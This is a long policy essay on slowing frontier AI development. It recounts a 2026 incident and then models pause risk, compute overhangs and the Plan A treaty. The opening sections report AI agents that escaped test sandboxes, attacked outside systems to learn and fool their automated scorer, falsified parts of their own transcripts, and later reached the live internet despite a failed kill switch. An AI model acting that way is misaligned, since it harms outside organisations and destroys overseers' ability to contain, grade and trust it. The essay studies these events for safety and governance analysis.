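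OpenAI therefore disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but that took about eight weeks from the first signs that staff saw. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

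Staff may also have raised concerns that led to no action. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

### Working out what had happened

Early accounts understated the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure of 700 with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the test answers, as people first thought. OpenAI's account, published on the same day, still lists looking up solutions as a primary reason for the attack.

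The difference affects the remedy. If agents are after the answers, a company can hide the answers better, but if they are trying to deceive whatever is grading them, the same behaviour could turn up in any scored test or training run.

METR's account is the best available, but it has limits. Two METR investigators and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Even this limited account came 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

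### What companies and governments did

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026, and the table counts from that date.

| Date | Response | Days since disclosure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the *Pacing the Frontier* letter | 7 | Nobody |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and new monitoring rules | 28 | OpenAI, by its own choice |
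| 4 September | Authors of state AI laws ask companies to agree on pacing | 45 | Nobody |
| 26 September | Press reports a second OpenAI pause | 67 | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 70 | The signatories, but only "morally" |
| Mid-October | The European Commission reportedly questions OpenAI and Anthropic | About 85 | Both companies, if it uses its legal powers |

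The incident did less to prompt the two fastest political responses than their dates suggest. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill reached the House two days after the disclosure, but the draft of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, before OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. In late June, one of the bill's sponsors had also introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

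In their open letter, the employees asked the US government for tools to manage AI's speed, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI had called in June for an international body with much the same purpose, a week after a related statement from Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. OpenAI endorsed the letter but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

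The incident still mattered. Lawmakers treated it as a rallying cry, and it seems to have rattled people who were used to arguing for speed. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Warning shots may have most of their effect by drawing attention to proposals that someone has already written. If so, the months before an incident are a good time to write them.

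#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's response is the clearest case of an incident changing a company's behaviour despite delays and added expense. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

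The incident was only one of two reasons. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. That decision followed from a capability test, and OpenAI might have made it even without the attack on Hugging Face.

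The second pause began after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service on 20 September, although OpenAI had meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

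OpenAI reacted much faster in September than it had in the spring and summer. It stopped its most advanced work within about six days over a less harmful case, whereas earlier it had taken no decisive action for eight weeks despite signs of forbidden internet access. But agents had again reached the internet from a restricted environment, two months after the first disclosure and despite the new controls. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

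#### Voluntary promises and existing powers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which asks companies to set up internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

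Some of these promises have led to action. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and it had begun working with them by November. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident hotline with China. But his November essay still offers only an early outline of what a US law on frontier AI might contain. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

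The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month. In October the same outlet relayed a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could do little about an incident like the one in July.

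The US government had also used binding powers earlier in the summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In both cases, officials were reacting to what the models could do.

In 2026, governments could act quickly where they already had the legal power, sometimes without an incident to prompt them. Where they lacked that power, the incident led to bills and promises. An assessor judging a slower path should therefore ask which powers governments would hold on the day of the next warning shot, which probably matters more than how alarmed people would be.

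### Response time and model generations

Counting from the disclosure makes the responses look faster than they were. OpenAI announced new rules on 18 August, 12 weeks after the internet access in late May, and the public knew nothing for the first two thirds of that time.

Meanwhile, models kept improving. By 7 August, 17 days after the disclosure, Astra was far enough along for OpenAI to test its hacking abilities. By 17 November, 17 weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI had released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own emergency measures came well within those 17 weeks, and the Accord took ten weeks. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored another AI bill, told Nextgov/FCW that Congress was struggling to keep up.

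Counting version numbers overstates the pace of AI progress, because some new models are only modest improvements. Suppose a real generation lasts six months, about the time between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A company that responds to a warning shot in four weeks has five months to spare before the next generation, and a voluntary agreement that takes ten weeks also arrives in time. A law that takes two years arrives four generations later. For it to arrive within one generation, AI progress would have to slow to a quarter of its speed.

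The problem would be far worse if five years of progress happened in one, as in Ord's example. Four weeks would then bring 20 weeks' worth of ordinary progress, ten weeks would bring nearly a year's worth, and the law that took two years would arrive after ten years' worth. Even the Accord, which took little more than a meeting and signatures, would come too late for the model that prompted it and for the next one.

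A modest slowdown would therefore mostly help companies, which can already respond within a model generation if they notice the problem. Legislatures would have the same chance only if the slowdown were much larger or they had passed the necessary laws in advance.

### One company's mistake?

The easiest way to dismiss the incident is to blame OpenAI, and some evidence supports this view. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests, and it later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

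The wider record makes this hard to accept. The attack was unusually large, but it was not rare for agents to get out of their tests. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from tests and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Amodei wrote in September that it would be a mistake to call the attack one company's failure, and that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

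### Fixing the symptom

People can also respond to a warning by removing the visible problem and leaving its cause. OpenAI did this unintentionally after the agents' activity crashed a shared server on 4 July. The security team closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the system, which also deleted the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

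The later response went deeper, with OpenAI training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such training removes the tendency to cheat or only makes it less visible, especially in agents that had tried to falsify their own transcripts. The 100-fold improvement produced by ChatGPT's normal setup leaves the same doubt, because it shows that the right surroundings can suppress the behaviour without changing the model.

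Smaller failures can be easier to learn from. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. It reported that staff trying out a model built for very long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The whole episode took place inside one company, where people could see the problem and had the authority to stop.

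### Getting used to incidents

People who read about escaped agents every few weeks may stop paying attention. There had already been many reports of AI incidents by late September, when OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The agencies found no sign of serious harm. If such reports are frequent, people could come to believe that AI incidents are embarrassing but harmless.

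The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI took its September failure more seriously than the signs it had seen in May and June, so its staff hadn't grown numb. After a run of incidents, the federal government chose a voluntary agreement. But Trump already thought fears about AI were overblown, so this doesn't show that repeated incidents had reduced his concern. A few months is also too short to measure public fatigue.

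Repeated incidents can make action more likely if someone keeps a record of them, because dozens of escapes across several companies are much harder to dismiss as bad luck than one. METR wants companies to log every serious incident and investigate the worst ones in depth, which would make each small failure more useful as evidence.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of a gradual path can point out that the attack happened when AI agents were capable enough to alarm people but not to cause a disaster. OpenAI disclosed its part within two days of noticing, let outsiders investigate and delayed its own research. The company most responsible for the failure made the largest changes, and it reacted faster the second time. If Amodei is right about what a stronger swarm could do, skipping the capability level of 2026's models might have made the first attack of this kind catastrophic.

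Sceptics can answer that the attack succeeded because people ignored earlier warnings, including an alert that staff had correctly traced to its source. Similar problems recurred within two months. By early December, the incident had led to no new binding US rule to stop companies from taking the same risks, and two stronger OpenAI models were already in use. Sceptics can also argue that capability tests, which can be done without anyone being harmed, prompted some of the firmest action of the year.

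Both sets of claims are consistent with the record, because the first is mostly about companies and the second is mostly about governments. Gradual progress gives a company that monitors its models a good chance to correct them. It protects much less against a company that doesn't monitor its models, or one that sees problems and carries on anyway, since only binding rules would help in those cases.

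A halt in frontier training would have mixed effects on warning shots. A three-year halt would give legislators enough time to act on the incidents of 2026, if they stayed interested. But there would be fewer new kinds of failure to hold their interest, and the first models trained afterwards could have 11 times the computing power of the last ones. Early warnings would then come mainly from companies' internal tests, which OpenAI wasn't watching in July.

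## Weigh longer exposure against faster catch-up

A pause leaves the world with one model for longer, and the catch-up afterwards brings stronger models in faster succession. The condition *E* > *v* × *L* compared the months gained and lost by their usefulness, but it left out what might go wrong while people wait. To compare the longer exposure with the faster catch-up, we need to measure the danger of each in the same unit.

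Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses hazard, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they still have it. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard, *H*, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe, *P*, is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

or about 11 percent in this case. It comes out slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. Going the other way, the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff corresponds to an *H* of ln 4, or about 1.386.

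### The model

The model follows a leading lab through takeoff, starting at the Automated Coder. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 along the way. Compute grows at a constant rate *G*, whatever the lab does with it:

*K* = *K*₀ × e^(*Gt*)

Here *K*₀ is the lab's compute at the Automated Coder and *t* is the number of months since then. As before, compute doubles every six months.

Capability rises at the speed

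d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

where *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research, which is half at full speed. The exponent ε is 1/2, which gives the square root used earlier. φ(*F*) measures how productive research is with a model of capability *F*, and it grows tenfold during takeoff. Combined with an eightfold increase in compute, this makes research 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three of its 18 months.

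Safety knowledge, *S*, accumulates at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = σ(*F*) × y(*s*)

where *s* is the share of compute in safety research, normally 5 percent. σ(*F*) is what a month of safety research yields at that share. (It has nothing to do with the elasticity σ in the debate about compute bottlenecks.) y(*s*) is the factor by which a different share speeds up learning. Returns diminish quickly, so putting all compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

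The last equation gives the hazard per month:

hazard = [h(*F*) + k(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

The first term in the brackets, h(*F*), is state hazard. The second is step hazard, which is k(*F*) per unit of capability gained, multiplied by the rate of gain. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both, and adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to *S* halves every later hazard.

Doubling the speed doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total step hazard stays the same and only the total state hazard depends on speed. Gan splits the danger of a full-speed takeoff evenly between step and state hazards, and places three quarters of that danger in the upper half of the capability range.

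### A year in which nobody learns anything

Suppose safety research achieves nothing (σ = 0) and the lab stops for 12 months when it reaches the Automated Coder. The model it holds has a low state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard.

Meanwhile, the lab's compute quadruples, which cuts the climb from 18 months to 11, as calculated earlier. The lab crosses even the last step about 1.35 times as fast, and spending less time at dangerous levels removes 0.201 of state hazard. The net change in hazard is 0.0282 − 0.201, or about −0.173. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 percent to just over 70.

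So a pause lowers the risk here even though nobody uses the time for anything, and the reduction comes entirely from the overhang. In this model, the last few levels before the end of takeoff are the most dangerous place to linger, and spare chips get the lab through them sooner. If compute stood still during the pause, the lab would resume the same climb, and the year of waiting would raise the risk to 75.7 percent.

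But a 12-month pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8, because the lab is then holding a more dangerous model. At month 15 the state hazard is about 0.05 a month, so waiting a year adds roughly 0.62 to the cumulative hazard. The faster climb afterward removes only about 0.25, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 7.7 percentage points.

Slowing down evenly also does worse than an early pause. If the lab cuts capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 7.7 percent, takeoff lasts 30 months. If nothing is learned, the risk rises by 5.4 points because the slower lab spends longer at every level, including the worst ones.

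People who worry about overhangs would draw the opposite conclusion, because they see the fast climb itself as the danger. The model leaves that danger out by assuming that step hazard is proportional to speed. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

### When speed itself adds danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) generalizes this relationship. The hazard per month from developing new technology is proportional to speed raised to a power, ζ. The time needed to cross a given stretch is inversely proportional to speed, so the total step hazard for the stretch is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total, as in Gan's model. Going faster lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

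Suppose a lab crosses one stretch of capability in four months, with a state hazard of 0.05 a month and a total step hazard of 0.2. The cumulative hazard is 4 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lab crosses the same stretch in two months, the total state hazard falls to 0.1. If the monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, its total stays at 0.2, and the cumulative hazard falls to 0.3, or a 26 percent chance. If the monthly step hazard grows with the square of speed, its total doubles to 0.4, and the cumulative hazard rises to 0.5, or a 39 percent chance.

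With the square, going slower than four months doesn't help in this example either. Crossing in eight months would give 0.4 of state hazard and 0.1 of step hazard, for a total of 0.5 again. Four months is the safest pace because state and step hazard are equal there. In Gan's scenario, they are equal throughout a full-speed takeoff. With the square and no safety learning, full speed would therefore already be the safest speed, and catching up faster could only increase the risk.

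The table applies different exponents to the whole takeoff. It keeps the rest of the scenario unchanged and still assumes that nobody learns anything. The first column of results shows the one-year pause. The second shows a three-year halt at the Automated Coder, using the central guess of 11 times the compute. Only the 70 percent figure is Gan's result; the others follow from the same equations.

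| Exponent on speed (ζ) | Risk after a one-year pause | Risk after a three-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 70% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 76% |
| 2 | 78% | 83% |

The one-year pause breaks even at an exponent of about 1.65, and the three-year halt at just below 1.5. A bigger overhang increases both the benefit when speed is harmless and the harm when it isn't.

Nobody has measured this exponent. It could be below 1 if a lab that advances quickly skips some models and so takes fewer separate risks. I think a value above 1 is more likely for AI, mainly because moving faster leaves less time for testing. Suppose each new model has a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic flaw, and testers miss a fifth of such flaws when they have eight weeks, leaving a risk of 0.4 percent per model. If they have only four weeks and miss two fifths, the risk is 0.8 percent. Doubling the speed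 then doubles the risk per model, as an exponent of 2 implies.

### The economists' case for speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless mostly favor faster progress. They are writing about technology in general, and the world may already have dangerous capabilities such as engineered pathogens. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving faster along the same path means less time at each dangerous level. Stopping forever is the worst choice, since a constant hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain. In one example, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65 percent.

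They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their model this raises the exponent at which a brief acceleration becomes harmful from 1 to

1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β measures how strongly risk falls when people sacrifice consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 2, a standard value, the limit is 1 + β. They take β to be above 1, so even the square of speed would be acceptable.

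That result depends on a government that responds immediately and gets the trade-off right. It also depends partly on safety measures that protect against several new technologies with the resources needed for one, and the paper acknowledges that its formula overstates this effect. During a takeoff lasting months, legislatures that need two years to pass a law would hardly react at all, so the lower limit of 1 seems the better guide.

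Their own counterexample describes the overhang problem quite well. Let the hazard be *A* × *x*, where *A* is dangerous technology and *x* is a factor that falls as safety measures improve over time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast *A* grows. If *x* is 1/(1 + *t*)² and *A* grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), about 14 percent. If *A* grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5 instead, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Speeding up AI without speeding up laws, institutions and human understanding is much closer to this case than to speeding up everything together.

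In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. They also write, in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM, that faster growth increases the risk from new technology if hazard rises more than proportionally with experimentation. The safest speed is then finite, as in the four-month example. 2PM takes the paper to mean that slowing down usually increases the risk to civilisation, a stronger claim than this passage supports.

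### Let safety research work

The analysis so far assumes that nobody learns anything by waiting, which is odd because learning is the main purpose of the pause. Gan puts the yield of safety research at 0.086 a month, so a month of research at the usual share reduces every later hazard by 8.3 percent.

Gan gets that number by working backwards. The AI Futures Project guessed that requiring companies to show that their models are safe would cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan represents this regime as a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder, with compute held fixed, and solves for the yield that produces 40 percent. A year of research adds 1.03 to *S* and multiplies later hazards by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. This reduces the hazard of 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 gives the required 40 percent. Readers therefore can't use the model to find out whether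 safety research works, but they can use it to calculate how well the research would have to work for a given pause to be worthwhile.

For a short pause, the test is whether

*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month of pause, *A* is now the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. It assumes that the lab afterwards repeats the climb at its old pace. At the Automated Coder the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, about 0.119, and the right side is 0.00235. Learning is worth about fifty times what exposure costs, so a pause there would pay even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as assumed. The balance worsens as the held model gets more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead. At the usual safety share, it turns negative at month 15.9.

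A lab could also learn 2.16 times as fast during the 12-month pause by moving its capability-research compute to safety. The risk then falls from 75 percent to about 15 percent if the lab repeats the full-speed climb afterwards, or to about 20 percent if it uses its extra compute to catch up. The risk is higher with catch-up mostly because a shorter climb leaves fewer months for safety research before the most dangerous models arrive.

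The earlier result reversed when step hazard was assumed to grow with the square of speed. Under that assumption, the same equations put the risk after a pause with uncontrolled catch-up at about 24 percent, which is worse than 20 percent but far better than 75 percent. The pause would still break even if safety research were only about a twentieth as productive as assumed. In this model, a one-year overhang can therefore make a pause at the Automated Coder backfire only if speed is dangerous and people learn almost nothing during the pause that still helps with later models.

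### Learn first, then repeat the climb

A lab can avoid the catch-up altogether. Gan proposes that it spend the pause entirely on safety research and then follow the original full-speed path, delaying every milestone by exactly the length of the pause. As the lab's compute grows, this path takes a smaller share of it. After a year the lab has four times the chips, so it needs only an eighth of them, instead of half, to follow the original path at the same pace. It can use the other seven eighths, including the overhang, for safety instead of speed.

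This plan is meant to let a government promise both that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late and that the total hazard never exceeds 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The delay is limited because a rival might overtake the lab. Whether anyone can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

The last model determines the minimum productivity of safety research. With no safety knowledge, that model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. If every chip does safety research at the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2. The 18-month climb and the year of delay give researchers 30 months. Since 17.2 ÷ 30 is 0.57, no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed.

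That minimum leaves no compute for building the model and doesn't account for step hazard. Learning first and then repeating the climb requires productivity of 69 percent. At that level, the lab starts the climb with safety knowledge of 1.96 and gains 2.78 during it, and its hazard reaches the ceiling just as takeoff ends. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. Nobody has shown whether another plan would work between 57 and 69 percent.

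Customers would get nothing for 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, so it is hard to imagine a company volunteering. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would get some compute while capability rises. The five-year loss would then be 4.1 percent, and the risk would again be about 8 percent.

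Learning first also depends on lessons from the Automated Coder still protecting people from much stronger models. The experiments on alignment training gave mixed evidence on this. Gan tested one case in which half the knowledge loses its value by the end of takeoff, and another in which the yield of safety research triples as models improve. In both, the lab pauses for 12 months, moves its research compute to safety, and then repeats the remaining climb in capability.

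| Yield of safety research | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting until there are better models to study adds at most about three points here, while losing half the knowledge subtracts about 15. Whether to pause now or later may therefore matter less than how much knowledge is lost, at least as long as the pause comes before the last few months.

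### Pausing just before deployment

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead recommends that, in many of the cases he considers, developers move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Part of the difference arises because in this paper he counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. Launching immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

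That comparison allows only two choices, now or never. Once developers can wait for safety to improve, the answer is much more cautious. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, Bostrom's life expectancies imply that people alive today would live longest with a wait of about two and a half years, when the risk would be about 3.4 percent. The risk would then be falling by some 2.3 points a year, and the benefit of that decline would roughly equal the loss from ordinary deaths during a longer wait. Bostrom's own results also give waits of a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. An earlier launch is better if safety improves very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

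Someone who also counts future generations would wait longer, because those generations would lose everything from extinction but little from a few years' delay. Bostrom sets that view aside here, though he found in earlier work that it could justify very long delays.

The other difference is when the danger begins. The late pause makes sense if most of the danger begins at full deployment, because a finished but confined AGI is then fairly safe to keep and very useful to study. In Gan's scenario, a model is dangerous as soon as it exists. At month 17 of a full-speed takeoff, one month before the end, pausing adds about 0.18 of hazard a month, while intensive safety research averts about 0.12. For the two to balance, confinement would have to remove a third of the held model's hazard, or almost three quarters if the pause came half a month later. However, if the yield of safety research had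 been rising towards triple its initial level, the month-17 pause would avert about 0.28 a month, more than it adds even without confinement.

The attack on Hugging Face counts against relying on confinement, because it came mostly from an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release. A pause before deployment protects people only from harm caused by deployment. Bostrom's advice would look much better if companies learned to confine their models reliably. One advantage of his approach is that researchers would be studying the same system they were about to release. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and Gan notes that Bostrom sees a compute overhang as one way this could happen.

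### Judgements that reverse the answer

The 75 percent, the 40 percent, the 18 months and the year before a rival catches up are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan chose the even split between state and step hazard and how the model has danger rise with capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's companion paper on agreements between countries, uses the same kind of hazard model, so if the two papers reached the same conclusion, that wouldn't be independent evidence.

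The pause still lowers the risk if the starting risk is smaller. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, every hazard would shrink in proportion, and the one-year pause without learning would lower the risk to about 8.8 percent. With the original starting risk, the pause also helps if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, though it lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.7.

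A pause can add more hazard than it saves if the model people keep during it is dangerous enough. In the scenario, that model's hazard is about 0.24 percent a month at the Automated Coder. If it were more than seven times as high, above about 1.7 percent a month, a year of waiting without learning would add more hazard than the faster climb saved. People disagree by far more than a factor of seven about how dangerous such a model would be.

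The comparison also depends on when the danger ends. The model includes risk only until takeoff ends, on the theory that a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the danger continues at that level of capability, moving faster at the end only brings the lab to another dangerous period sooner, and most of the supposed benefit of the overhang disappears.

Whether an even slowdown raises or lowers a lab's risk depends on how productive its safety research is. Cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, with 25 percent going to safety, lowers the risk by 59 points at the assumed productivity and by 15 points at a quarter of it. At a hundredth of the assumed productivity, the same cut raises the risk by nearly five points. The effect of an early pause depends less on productivity, because the lab waits while it has the least dangerous model.

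Companies could start to replace some of these guesses with data. They could record how many serious flaws their testers miss when the time between models shrinks, which would help estimate the exponent and show whether faster progress leaves more flaws behind. They could also test last year's safety methods on this year's models, as Anthropic has begun to do, and publish how much protection remains. This would show whether a pause produces knowledge that lasts. Neither test would measure the chance of losing control of AI.

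## Choose a form of slowdown that limits the build-up

A rule that restricts one input to AI progress lets the others build up. If governments restrict software, unused chips accumulate. Restricting chips still lets better methods build up, but developers can use them as they arrive. The design of a slowdown can therefore affect how much builds up and whether anyone can use all of it at once.

### Plan A holds back software and keeps building chips

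The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040, and the AI Futures Project says it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group recommends the plan but doesn't expect it to happen.

Under the deal, companies mostly stop improving their software around 2030. The world's AI compute keeps growing, about fivefold a year until 2033 and then 1.3- to 2-fold a year until 2040. Companies may still invent better methods but must publish them, and an international Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. AI therefore improves mainly because models get bigger. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, frontier development stops for five years.

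This looks like a strange choice given the risk of overhangs, because no other serious proposal deliberately builds up so much hardware. The main reason is that big models may be safer. A company with plenty of compute can reach a given level of capability with a very large model that reasons in words people can read, whereas a company with little compute would be tempted to use a smaller model that reasons in "neuralese", streams of numbers that nobody can read. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning makes readable models more valuable. But that trend appeared while compute was growing very fast, so extra chips alone don't keep reasoning readable, and the Consortium would also have to forbid the less readable alternatives.

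Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because few companies can design or make them. Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, countries that don't trust each other would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both sides can audit. Publishing all research lets outsiders check what companies are doing. It also lets dozens of companies catch up, so no small group controls superintelligence alone.

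The AI Futures Project says it added a safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction because of the danger of a very fast takeoff after a collapse. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If China catches the United States cheating, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres, and the United States can do the same to China.

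### The dry tinder objection

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. He argues that the chips would make the pause less stable and its collapse more dangerous. A takeoff that would have lasted a year might take weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and perhaps a day by 2040. The Consortium's list of banned methods would add to the problem because a cheater could adopt them all at once. As more countries and companies gained enough chips and know-how, each would have reason to fear that another was about to move first.

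How much a faster takeoff matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. If takeoff is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. But if the risk is only 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

The threat of destruction has to deter anyone from cheating, and Davidson sees three difficulties. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and by then a cheater could have copied its models and methods elsewhere. The cheater might also disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Finally, the other government might decide not to carry out the threat.

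The first two difficulties are most serious if takeoff could finish within days. If it takes weeks or months, as the time needed for training suggests, inspectors who need a few days would usually still be in time. A slower takeoff helps much less with the third difficulty.

The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also discourage countries from enforcing a slowdown. If the United States cheated, China might leave the American data centres alone because it expected to lose its own in return. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

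China could even end up further behind. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Both also store chips out of each other's reach. The United States owns 80 percent of the stored compute and China owns 8 percent. If they destroyed all the compute that wasn't in storage, China would fall from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

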